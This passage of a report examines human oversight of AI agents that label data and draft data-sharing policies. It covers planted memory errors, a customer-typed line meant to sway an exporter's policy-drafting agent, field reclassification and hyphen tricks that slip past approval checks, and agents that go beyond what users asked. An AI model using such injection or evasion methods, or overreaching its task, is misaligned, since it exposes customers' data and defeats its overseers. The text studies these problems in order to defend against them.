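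The arrangement helps because the steward has to give a reason. A colleague can easily confirm that "the bulletin excludes this serial number" but has no way to check a hunch. The arrangement works less well if the right answer isn't among the candidates. If the fault came from a loose wire, for example, one of the two tags would still have the higher margin, and the steward would have to refuse it and get a third candidate added.

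She might also know the answer but struggle to express it as an argument with a score. She might then be tempted to adjust the arguments until they produce the right label. An algorithm by Yin and colleagues could help her do this, because it works backwards from a desired result to the changes in an argument graph that would produce it. They tested it on graphs without loops, so it would need adapting. They intend it for uses such as fitting film recommendations to someone's taste, where working backwards from the preferred result is harmless. If she used it here, the governance record would contain reasons she found after making up her mind.

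*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the person more direct control. It helps people build arguments from a set of documents. The model can propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only when a person promotes them. The person can also override the model's assessment of whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, or temporarily set the evidence aside to see what depends on it. In one scenario, a lawyer sets aside an inspector general's report, and a claim loses half its support. The same test would have helped the warranty steward notice that two of the arguments for Sensor came from one record. Vink and colleagues tried the system with only four experts, so it is too early to say whether it helps people reach better conclusions.

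It would be simplest to let the steward choose the label outright, as long as the record shows that she went against the scores and why. Her decision would then replace the engine's choice instead of only blocking it.

Some objections are outside her authority however the software works. Changing α or the way agents assign base scores would affect every later label, so those decisions belong with the people responsible for the policy. And a correct label can still lead to a bad action. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) describe contesting a decision as checking whether it is permissible under the organisation's governance framework. For the suspension of the forty analysts, that check was up to the head of sales, not the steward. (Relabelling can itself change who may read the data, which makes it partly a policy decision.)

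### The governance record

Akhtar and Freeman propose saving every decision with the material it was based on. The warranty record would hold the versions of the claim, telemetry, technician's note, bulletin and glossary that the agents used, along with both candidate tags and all the arguments. It would also identify the model and prompt versions, the steward, and her reason for each edit. S3 would stay in the record with its original strength and the reason for its rejection. The claim's original fault code would stay too, because the new tag is an interpretation of the claim and doesn't replace it.

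This record is more useful than a log entry with a name and the word "approved". If a customer disputes the tag a year later, someone who never met the steward can see that she checked the serial number. Managers can also look for patterns, such as stewards repeatedly rejecting the same agent's arguments.

But a record with no edits could mean that the agents got everything right or that the steward clicked through without reading. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, makes the second more likely. Requiring a short reason for authorising a label helps a little, though people can paste the same sentence every time.

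The record is also only as reliable as the database that holds it. Akhtar and Freeman want an append-only log, where users can add entries but not change or delete existing ones. Their reference implementation doesn't have one yet, so if a reviewer edits an argument twice, the second edit overwrites the first.

### When a decision becomes a precedent

A steward's correction can save work on the next similar case. If the decision about the mixed-air sensor goes into a searchable index, the agents can retrieve it when another air handler of that model arrives. A mistake in the decision would spread in the same way.

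Experiments on other kinds of agent suggest that this risk is serious. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on 76 tasks that they had solved every time without stored experience. When the agents had access to past solutions, those solutions visibly shaped the mistake in 115 failed runs. The agents tended to follow the old solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory, and the agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a good reason to show the manual to both the agents and the steward, even when a precedent seems to settle the matter.

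Akhtar and Freeman's safeguard is a promotion gate: only a verified record can become a precedent, and the system logs who promoted it. Some evidence suggests that being selective helps. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of adding records to a driving agent's memory. With a strict filter, the agent at first performed worse than a comparison agent whose examples had been corrected, but overtook it after roughly 2,000 runs. According to the same study, some wrong records get in even when people inspect the agent's work.

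A reviewer can therefore demote a precedent, which flags the decisions that relied on it. Suppose twelve other air handlers received the mixed-air label because of the first decision, and an engineer then discovers that the manual was wrong. Demoting that decision puts the twelve labels on a list for review, but the labels and any copies in other systems stay as they are until someone changes them.

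The system also needs to flag decisions beyond the first twelve, since some of those twelve may have become precedents themselves. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how this happens in agents that draw general rules from experience. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does next, and the agent then derives a new rule from the result. To find every affected label, the system would have to record which precedents each decision used and trace those links through all later decisions.

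Removing a bad precedent may not be enough either. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct record, a corrupted one or none. Deleting the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task. The reviewer should probably promote a corrected decision when demoting the old one.

The gate and demotion have been described but not implemented. The reference implementation starts with a set of precedents but never adds verified decisions to it, so nobody has measured how far a wrong decision would spread before a reviewer caught it.

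### The cost of reviewing everything

Arguing every label in full would take a lot of time. Akhtar and Freeman propose triage: at the invented site, the 18 ambiguous points would get the full process and the other 229 a shorter review of the evidence. The system would still save nothing without a steward's approval. If a short review took two minutes, the 229 would fill almost a full working day for one building. This estimate is a guess because Akhtar and Freeman have not measured the workload, and the reference implementation has no triage step.

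*Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves far less for people to review. Several language models label each point independently, and a person sees only the labels on which they disagree. In tests on data from two buildings, the method labelled points more accurately than the alternatives tested. Of the four rules tried for what counts as disagreement, the most lenient sent the fewest labels to review. But agreement between models is weak protection against a misleading name. If the models all misread "DISCH" as discharge air, nobody would check the manual.

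Akhtar and Freeman concede that requiring a steward for every correction may delay even low-risk edits that are easy to reverse. They suggest that a later version might automatically correct a spelling mistake in a point's description, but only if the evidence is unambiguous and the sensor's class stays the same. The system would also have to keep the original text, the reason for the change and a way to undo it.

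The delay could do more harm at the hearing-aid company than in a building. If the agent finds diagnoses at two in the morning and has to wait for approval before saving the label "health", any rule that depends on the label has no effect until the steward gets to work. The company could let the agent apply the stricter label immediately and require the steward's approval to keep or remove it.

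## Who may publish a data-sharing policy: an experiment on trade dataspaces

The steward's labels control access inside one company. Once the company shares data with others, the same labels help determine what outsiders can read.

Suppose the hearing-aid company exports devices to a chain of clinics in Norway. Each shipment needs a certificate of origin, which records where the goods were made and names the exporter, the producer and the consignee (the party that receives the goods). A customs broker needs the product code and the country of origin, while a competitor would like to know who the company's customers are. IDSA's *Policies*, part of the International Data Spaces Association's rulebook, rates shipping information as needing medium protection because it can reveal business relations.

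The company could share its certificates through a dataspace. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Components* describes a dataspace as an agreement among several organisations, which may be direct competitors, together with the infrastructure they use to share data. Each member keeps its data on its own systems and runs a connector, the software that offers the data to other members and controls transfers.

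### From a policy to an agreement

Members of a dataspace write their sharing rules in a form that software can evaluate, usually the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), the web standard for the language, builds a policy from rules. A permission allows an action on data, a prohibition forbids one, and a duty is something a party must do. Constraints narrow a rule, for example by limiting it to one purpose or setting an end date. The hearing-aid company might permit a broker to read product codes for customs clearance, forbid it to read the declared value, and impose a duty to remove the names.

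Publishing such a policy as an offer doesn't yet give anyone access. As Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Control Plane* explains, the provider's connector shows each member a catalogue of the offers open to that member. The broker's connector picks an offer and negotiates. If the negotiation succeeds, the two sides have an agreement that contains the policy, and the broker can request the data. As an enforcement point for access, the provider's connector checks the request against the agreement and refuses a transfer the agreement doesn't permit.

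The connector does not enforce everything in the agreement, though. Eclipse's connector, EDC, can refuse to send a certificate but has no component that removes the names from one, so the duty to remove them exists only in the contract. That is tolerable when the recipient is a company running an ordinary application, because the provider can sue the company. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, argue that it is not tolerable when the recipient uses AI agents, which can call tools nobody listed in advance and pass work to agents the provider doesn't know about.

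### An agent that drafts the rules

Agents could also save data providers work. Thousands of small exporters keep their records in tables they designed themselves, and someone has to map each table to the dataspace's shared vocabulary and write a policy for it. Lee and Lee, who work at the Korea Trade Network, propose leaving the drafting to an agent that runs inside the exporter's systems. The agent reads column names and sample values, then proposes a mapping, a policy and a sensitivity class for each field.

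Software for parts of this work already exists. *AgentODRL* (2025), for example, presents a group of agents that turn plain-language rules into ODRL. Lee and Lee inspected how it and three similar systems were evaluated, and found no step in any of them where a person or a rule decides whether the output may take effect. Four systems is a small sample, and it's reasonable for researchers to test only whether a generated policy is accurate. But in a dataspace, the connector enforces whatever policy the provider publishes, even if it's wrong.

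Lee and Lee use the term "authorship hazard" for the danger that agents may write the rules that are supposed to bind them. They argue that the hazard exists even though the agent drafting the exporter's policy and the agent reading the broker's data usually belong to different companies, because the reader can influence the drafter. A customer could type "consignee names are public information" into the delivery instructions on an order, and the exporter's agent might read that sentence as a sample value and classify the field accordingly. If one company both provides and consumes data on the same agent platform, the drafter and the reader may be the same agent.

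Their rule allows an agent to be a subject of a policy but never its "author", meaning whoever makes the policy binding. An agent may still write the entire draft.

Agents can do much useful work without that power. In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval and Natural Language Driven Data Processing*, Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) built agents that find datasets and negotiate agreements for a consumer with no person involved. The providers' connectors check the consumer's credentials independently of the model. In 600 runs that tested geographic limits, the connectors blocked every unauthorised request. An agent meant to verify the results hallucinated in about 1% of these cases, but according to the logs, no data left the providers. These agents chose among policies that others had published, which is much safer than writing them.

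The line is less clear when an agent negotiates for the seller. *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes a pilot in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settled the price and sharing conditions in around 80 seconds, and reached agreement about 95% of the time. The companies still had to conclude any binding contract themselves. At that speed, one pair of agents could send up to 45 agreements an hour to the person who has to approve them.

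### Two channels to publication

An agent can affect a published policy in two ways. It would use what Lee and Lee call the authorisation channel by publishing the policy itself, and it uses the influence channel by writing a draft that persuades a person to publish it.

The design closes the authorisation channel by preventing the agent from publishing. The publishing software accepts a draft only with an approval artefact, a digital record that a separate service issues after a person approves that draft. The agent cannot access the publishing software or the approval service.

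A consumer's agent might still get around this by slipping a more generous policy into an agreement during negotiation. Lee and Lee tried this in twelve negotiations on a test version of EDC. When a request contained a wider permission than the published one, the provider's connector sent back its own stored policy, and the consumer's connector rejected the mismatch. The three agreements that went through all matched the policy the provider had stored at the time.

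After the provider widened a policy, a consumer who quoted the old, narrower offer received the wider policy. This is a small concern for providers, because a mistake in a published policy can take effect even for members who are responding to the earlier version.

Lee and Lee measured only one part of the closed channel, the negotiation rule. They did not test attacks on the publishing software or the approval service, and the argument assumes that both are secure.

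The influence channel can't be closed in the same way, because a person reads what the agent wrote. If the hearing-aid company's approver signs every draft without examining it, the agent in effect decides what the company publishes.

### The approval stage

Lee and Lee try to make a bad approval harder to obtain and easier to notice. The approver sees each draft as a set of changes to the published version, so a new permission is easier to spot than it would be among unchanged lines. A first publication has no earlier version to compare with, so it always gets the stricter review, whose checklist includes assigning or confirming the sensitivity class of every field.

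Software then compares the draft with the published policy and flags changes that widen access. These include a new permission, a looser constraint, a weaker prohibition or duty, and a new recipient. The software also flags any change it can't classify as widening or narrowing access. Flagged drafts need two approvers. Unflagged drafts go through the ordinary process, which also ends with a person's decision.

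The software rejects drafts that contain actual data values, because a mapping that included sample consignees would disclose the customers it is meant to protect. This check is easy to get around. In Lee and Lee's tests, it caught a sensitive value that was copied exactly or had its capitals and spacing changed, but when hyphens replaced the spaces, it missed the value in two of five places.

Each approver may handle only a limited number of flagged drafts per period, and the rest wait in a queue whose length everyone can see. This should reduce rubber-stamping caused by overload. The queue length won't reveal an approver who signs ten drafts a day without reading them, because that person's queue is short too.

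Finally, the approval applies only to the exact draft that the person saw. The approval service computes a hash of the draft, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and includes it in the artefact. The artefact works once and soon expires. If an agent edits the draft after approval, the publishing software won't publish it. The hash doesn't help if the approver's screen shows different text from what the software reads, which is a known trick with source code.

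### Moving one field to another class

None of the checks on the wording of a policy would catch the attack that Lee and Lee consider sharpest. Their example policy sorts the fields of a certificate into three classes:

- F0 holds public trade facts, such as the product code and country of origin.
- F1 holds commercial quantities, such as weight and declared value.
- F2 holds the identities of the exporter, consignee and producer.

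The policy lets a broker's agent read F0 and F1 for customs clearance and imposes a duty to anonymise F2. If the broker's agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent may read only F0.

Now suppose the exporter's agent proposes moving "consignee" from F2 to F0. The policy keeps exactly the same text, but it has different effects:

| | Consignee in F2 | Consignee in F0 |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's agent asks for the consignee | Denied | Permitted |
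| Its sub-agent asks for the consignee | Denied | Permitted |
| Fields the duty anonymises | Exporter, consignee, producer | Exporter, producer |

An approver may well mistake this for a label correction. The duty still runs on every certificate, so nothing looks broken, but it now leaves the Norwegian clinics' name in place.

The problem also exists outside this prototype. According to the Eclipse Dataspace Components project, a provider can attach a policy to every dataset with a given property, and the connector works out which datasets match when a request arrives. If one policy covers everything in the category "gold" and a looser one covers "standard", changing a dataset's category changes its protection without anyone editing a policy.

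Lee and Lee therefore treat any change of class as a change of policy. They would move the classes from the exporter's own mapping to a central registry, which does not exist yet. An agent could still propose a class, but they would send every reclassification to two approvers and mark for review all existing agreements that refer to the field.

Their rule also covers moves to a stricter class, because these can widen access. If a policy lets an auditor read all F2 fields, for example, moving a field up to F2 would show it to the auditor. Likewise, before the hearing-aid company lets its agent apply the label "health" at two in the morning, it should make sure that the label only ever restricts access.

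### Ninety edits, 344,512 requests each

Lee and Lee preregistered a test of which edits such checks would miss, fixing its rules, software and analysis before they generated the edits. They took this precaution because an audit of their earlier test had found repeated edits and an evaluator that ignored prohibitions and recipients.

The new test starts from the certificate policy, with an added prohibition on reading the declared value. It applies 90 edits to this starting point, one at a time. Before and after each edit, the software evaluates the same 344,512 requests, which combine seven requesters, eight purposes, and different actions and selections of fields.

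Of the 90 edits, 75 changed who could read something or weakened a duty. Lee and Lee then checked which of the 75 would pass a classifier that reads only the policy text. Their conditions for flagging an edit could be read narrowly or broadly, so they tested both. For example, "removes a prohibition" covers only deletion on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it also covers limiting the prohibition to fewer people or purposes.

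| Type of edit | Edits | Changed access or duties | Missed, narrow reading | Missed, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Widen a constraint | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Delete, disable or narrow a duty | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Change who receives a right | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Relax the limit on sub-agents | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
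| Move a field to a less sensitive class | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | 39 | 6 |

The classifier missed all six reclassifications on either reading, and could not have caught them, because they do not appear in its input text. In the test, moving one identity field to F0 allowed 80 requests that the policy had denied, 64 for the broker's agent and 16 for its sub-agent. When Lee and Lee added a rule sending every reclassification to review, the classifier flagged all six.

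The narrow reading missed a surprising 33 of the 69 text edits that had an effect. Most of the missed edits kept a prohibition but made it apply to less. An attacker who knew the rule would leave the prohibition in place and add an exception. The broad reading caught all 69, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect, while the narrow reading flagged two of those. An organisation copying this design should use the broad reading and expect more reviews.

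These counts are exact for the 90 edits but don't measure how often such edits occur in practice. The same author wrote the edits, the evaluator and the classifier, and the evaluator reimplements the paper's rules outside any connector. "Flagged" means only that two people would see the edit, and nobody has tested whether they would refuse it.

### How many approvers a dataspace needs

Lee and Lee estimate the staffing for a central pool of approvers with a simple inequality. The pool keeps up as long as

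Nλ[π + (1 − π)e] ≤ KC

Each of *N* participants submits λ drafts per period. A share π of these drafts are first publications, and the software flags a share *e* of the rest. Each of *K* approvers can do *C* reviews per period, and the simulations set *C* at 20.

Lee and Lee's range of one approver per 20 to 138 participants comes from two cases, each with 1,000 exporters and approvers who can handle 20 reviews per period. In the first, each exporter submits a draft every five periods, 5% of drafts are first publications, and 71% of the rest are flagged. This produces about 145 reviews per period, which requires 7.25 approvers, or one for every 138 exporters. In the second, every exporter submits one draft per period and all drafts are first publications, which requires 50 approvers, or one for every 20 exporters.

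The range probably understates how many approvers are needed. The formula counts one review for each flagged draft, although the design requires two approvers. If both reviews count against capacity, the range becomes one approver per 10 to 69 participants. The formula also omits ordinary reviews of unflagged drafts.

In another respect it may overstate the need. The 71% comes from an earlier set of 380 drafts, 290 of them attacks. Without the extra rules on classes, vocabulary and data values, the software flagged 37% of the same set. Lee and Lee calculate that if 99% of drafts were harmless and 2% of the harmless ones changed a class, the software would flag only 2.8%. The 1,000 exporters would then need about 15 reviews per period, less than one person's work.

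But that saving depends on most drafts being updates. Every first publication gets the stricter review, and Lee and Lee expect most drafts to be first publications in their setting, where small exporters are still joining. If 80% of drafts were first publications, the same exporters would generate at least 160 reviews per period, however few attacks there were. The share of drafts sent to review under the broad reading is also unknown, because the 380 drafts were tested under the narrow reading and the 90 edits include no ordinary business changes.

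Alternatively, each exporter could approve its own drafts and send the centre only changes to classes, shared vocabulary or the classifier. The exporter knows its own customers, so it is better placed than a central approver to notice that "consignee" shouldn't be public. The number of exporters this system can serve depends on the share of drafts that still go to the centre. With three central approvers and 0.6 drafts per exporter per period, a single pool that approves every draft can serve 100 to 250 exporters. The divided system can serve 292 if 34% of drafts go to the centre, as in the earlier set, and 5,000 if only 2% do. Nobody has measured this share in a working dataspace.

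An attacker could also try to keep the approvers busy with harmless drafts that trigger a flag. In the simulation, a quota for each participant cut the number of the attacker's drafts that approvers handled from 3,860 to 84 and raised the number for everyone else from 3,340 to 7,116.

### Prompts against a compiled constraint

Even a well-reviewed policy protects the clinics' name only if something carries out the duty to remove it. Lee and Lee compared two ways of handling that duty when a broker's agent requests a certificate. In the first, the agent's prompt contains the duty, and the agent receives the full certificate. In the second, software compiles the duty into a constraint on the tool call, and a gateway between the tool and the model deletes the F2 fields before the certificate reaches the model.

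Protected values reached the model's input in all 105 cases with the prompt and in none of the 105 with the compiled constraint. The first result does not measure how well models follow instructions, because the test ran no model and nothing filtered the certificate before it entered the prompt. The second result does test the software, which derived the right constraint and applied it without deleting permitted fields. With 105 cases, the true failure rate on certificates of this kind could still be as high as about 3.5%.

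A good model gives some protection against leaks, but the provider can't choose which model the broker uses, and the consignee's name reaches a system outside the provider's control even if the answer omits it. Lee and Lee ran nine model configurations. When a task was designed to extract the names and only the prompt protected them, the final answer leaked a protected value in 56 of 219 trials. One small open-weight model produced 47 of those leaks, and three configurations never leaked. In a separate study of answers with only prompts as protection, 27 of the 52 leaks came from refusals, in which the model quoted the name while declining to reveal it.

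The compiled constraint failed on free text. When a certificate's remarks contained a protected name, or a permitted field contained a fragment of one, the gateway had no F2 field to delete, and the name got through in all seven cases that Lee and Lee could score. Real trade documents mix structured fields with remarks and scans, in proportions nobody has measured. A cautious provider could put the whole remarks field in F2, but brokers would then lose the handling instructions often written there.

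Small exporters may also be identifiable from data that doesn't name them. If only one company in a region makes hearing aids, the product code and origin may be enough to identify it.

### What exists and what is modelled

The parts of the design are at quite different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gateway that removes named fields | Built and tested |
| A duty to suppress F2, carried through a negotiated agreement | Built as an extension to EDC's test version; not a standard term |
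| Central registry of sensitivity classes | Modelled in the 90-edit test; not built |
| Decisions by field, purpose and sub-agent inside EDC | Not built; a separate program makes them |
| Approval queue | Simulated, with no human approvers |
| Provider's limit on what sub-agents may read | Designed; not evaluated as a working mechanism |
| Defence against permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result | Not designed |

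The limit on sub-agents has a gap even as designed, because the broker's agent can read the declared value and paste it into its sub-agent's prompt without the connector detecting it.

### Revoking an agreement

If a provider discovers a bad agreement, EDC can suspend or terminate a data transfer under way. A provider can also write an end date into the policy. An agreement without one stays in force as long as its other conditions hold.

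Ending the agreement itself is less settled. The core specification of the Dataspace Protocol, the common rules that let connectors negotiate, left out a way to retire existing agreements, and in July 2025 a contributor proposed an extension to add one. In a mailing list reply, *DSP extension for Contract Retirement*, Jim (2025) wanted to keep the feature separate because cancellation may depend on policies and legal conditions that vary widely.

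The EDC version that Lee and Lee tested can retire an agreement, but it records this in a separate register and leaves the agreement itself unchanged. Software that reads only the agreement therefore has no way of knowing about the revocation. They measured what happens when a client keeps asking for permission after the provider revokes:

| What the client checks | First refusal | Requests allowed after revocation |
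|---|---|---|
| Agreement and register, at every action | 34 milliseconds | 0 |
| The same, but reusing each answer for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 99 |
| The same, but reusing each answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 591 |
| Agreement only, at every action | None within 30 seconds | 439 |

The client in this test sent up to about twenty requests a second. An agent that calls a tool once a second would complete about five requests during a five-second delay. That may matter little if the data are product codes, but a lot if they are a customer list.

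Checking at every action adds about 20 milliseconds to a tool call, or one second to a plan with fifty steps. Lee and Lee accept that some readers will find this delay too long. It seems small, since a language model may well spend longer than that on a single step, although connectors further apart than those on the test system would be slower. The check also makes the agent depend on the connector being available. During an outage, a client that reuses answers keeps permitting requests until its last answer expires.

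Every sub-agent's authority under this design also comes from the same agreement, so revoking the agreement cuts off all of them, and removing just one means amending it. The IDSA position paper that Turkmayali edited instead proposes giving each agent a credential that links it to a legally responsible organisation. One agent's credential could then be withdrawn without affecting the others, but the dataspace would have two systems controlling what an agent may do, and they could conflict. Lee and Lee prefer a single decision based on the agreement.

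If the hearing-aid company finds that an approver mistakenly allowed "consignee" into F0, it should revoke the policy first and correct the class afterwards, because every request made before then can disclose another customer. Neither step recovers the names that brokers' agents have already read.

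## How people respond when agents ask for approval

The approver who let "consignee" into the public class could have refused, but the right to refuse is of little use to someone who approves requests without examining them. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says human oversight is meaningful only if it actively improves decisions rather than being a formality.

Much of the evidence on how people respond to agents' requests comes from programmers using coding agents, and a good deal of it from one company, Anthropic, reporting on its own product. Anthropic's figures cover shell commands and software projects, so they are only suggestive evidence of how a data owner would respond to a request for health records.

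### Approval rates and what they hide

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign of approval fatigue, where people who face many prompts stop paying attention to them.

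A high approval rate is weak evidence that people approve requests without reviewing them. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and someone who never looks approves 100%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual prompts, which is stronger evidence. Even so, a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design.

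To measure whether people pay attention to approval requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

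The testers were not risking projects of their own, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result.

People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested overreach, where an agent does more than its task calls for. Participants who approved actions one at a time refused 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (about 60%). Catch rates clearly depend a lot on the setting. Neither experiment used a data owner's requests.

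Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A data owner could have the same difficulty. For example, a head of sales asked to approve "Grant SELECT on sales to user 17" couldn't tell from the prompt that the table contains diagnoses.

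Some people understand the prompt and approve it anyway because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This matters if a company plans to give an agent more freedom after, say, a hundred approvals in a row.

### The classifier that replaced some prompts

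In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and edits inside the project run without review, and a classifier checks most other actions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them and decides which to block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the others. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

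In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake is easy to make with data requests. If the head of sales tells an agent to "sort out access for the recall", she has not agreed to release every patient's hearing test.

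The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the result. Human reviewers usually read the agent's explanation, and probably should, but it would be sensible to show them the facts from the enforcement point first.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

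### From veto to stop

People supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run unprompted in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

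Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but not every interruption is a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

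These users have moved from the veto override to the stop override. This suits programming, where version control can usually restore the old file. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface appeared irreversible. Data releases and deletions are often irreversible, so they still need a veto.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying inattentive supervision long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They did worse at monitoring than the volunteers who worked without it.

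They made errors of omission, missing events that the computer had failed to point out, and errors of commission, following a recommendation that contradicted both their training and the correct readings in front of them. Never opening an alert because Purview's triage agent had marked it "less urgent" would be an error of omission, and approving a bad grant at the hearing-aid company because the agent recommended it would be an error of commission.

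People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, found it in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how these professionals chose between applicants when they had advice from an AI and when they did not.

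The applicants were 528 members of the public. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality.

Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. 460 professionals chose without advice, 474 received advice from the fair model and 477 received advice from the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

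The warning evidently wasn't enough, because the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without advice favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

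The professionals often rejected the model's advice, though. Even when the model put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Human oversight reduced the bias without removing it, so a company that had applied the generic model's advice automatically would probably have discriminated more.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because people overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they preferred. An override right can therefore introduce bias as well as correct it. A company that logs overrides of its access agent should check, for instance, whether the head of sales releases data more readily to her own staff than to the repair department.

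In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also had no way of learning whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Data owners need the same information, because they may never learn that they wrongly approved a disclosure.

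### Predicting what a person would allow

If software could predict which requests a person would allow, it could handle those and leave the person more time for the rest. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, the participants decided whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

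Five of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need. Every permission question came with a warning that this might happen, but 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they had wrongly thought it was needed, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict people's answers. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with predictions based on people who answered similarly. The system was right 85.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for always predicting yes, since people allowed most requests. For people with no earlier decisions on record, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes.

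The most serious error is granting a request that the person would have refused. The model granted about 350 of the 2,319 requests that people had refused (15.2%), compared with 30.6% when it had no history. It also refused 14.8% of the requests that people had allowed, but those errors are usually easier to correct.

Wu and colleagues suggest acting only on confident predictions and leaving the rest to the user. At a strict setting, the model's accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only about a quarter of the requests.

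The 85.1% figure also excludes the least settled answers. Wu and colleagues tested only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total. In the rest, participants asked to decide again next time, and these may well be the cases where a person's judgement matters most.

A more basic problem with using such a model for governance is that it learns what people choose, whether or not they choose well. If the head of sales approves everything after four in the afternoon, a model trained on her record would learn to approve those requests, and could do so at any hour. She is also deciding about other people's health records, so matching her preferences is not enough. Such a model could reasonably sort her queue, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release records.

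### A thousand requests a day

Suppose the hearing-aid company's agents send one reviewer 1,000 requests a day, ten of which are harmful. She catches 60% of the harmful requests she sees when she is unhurried and 20% when she is overloaded. These figures are invented.

If a reviewer checks every request in an eight-hour day, she has 29 seconds for each. She is overloaded, so she catches only two of the ten harmful requests. If she reviews only 100, she has almost five minutes for each and catches 60% of the harmful requests among them. The number she catches then depends on how the company picks the 100.

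| What she reviews | Harmful requests among them | Caught | Let through, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A random tenth | 1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
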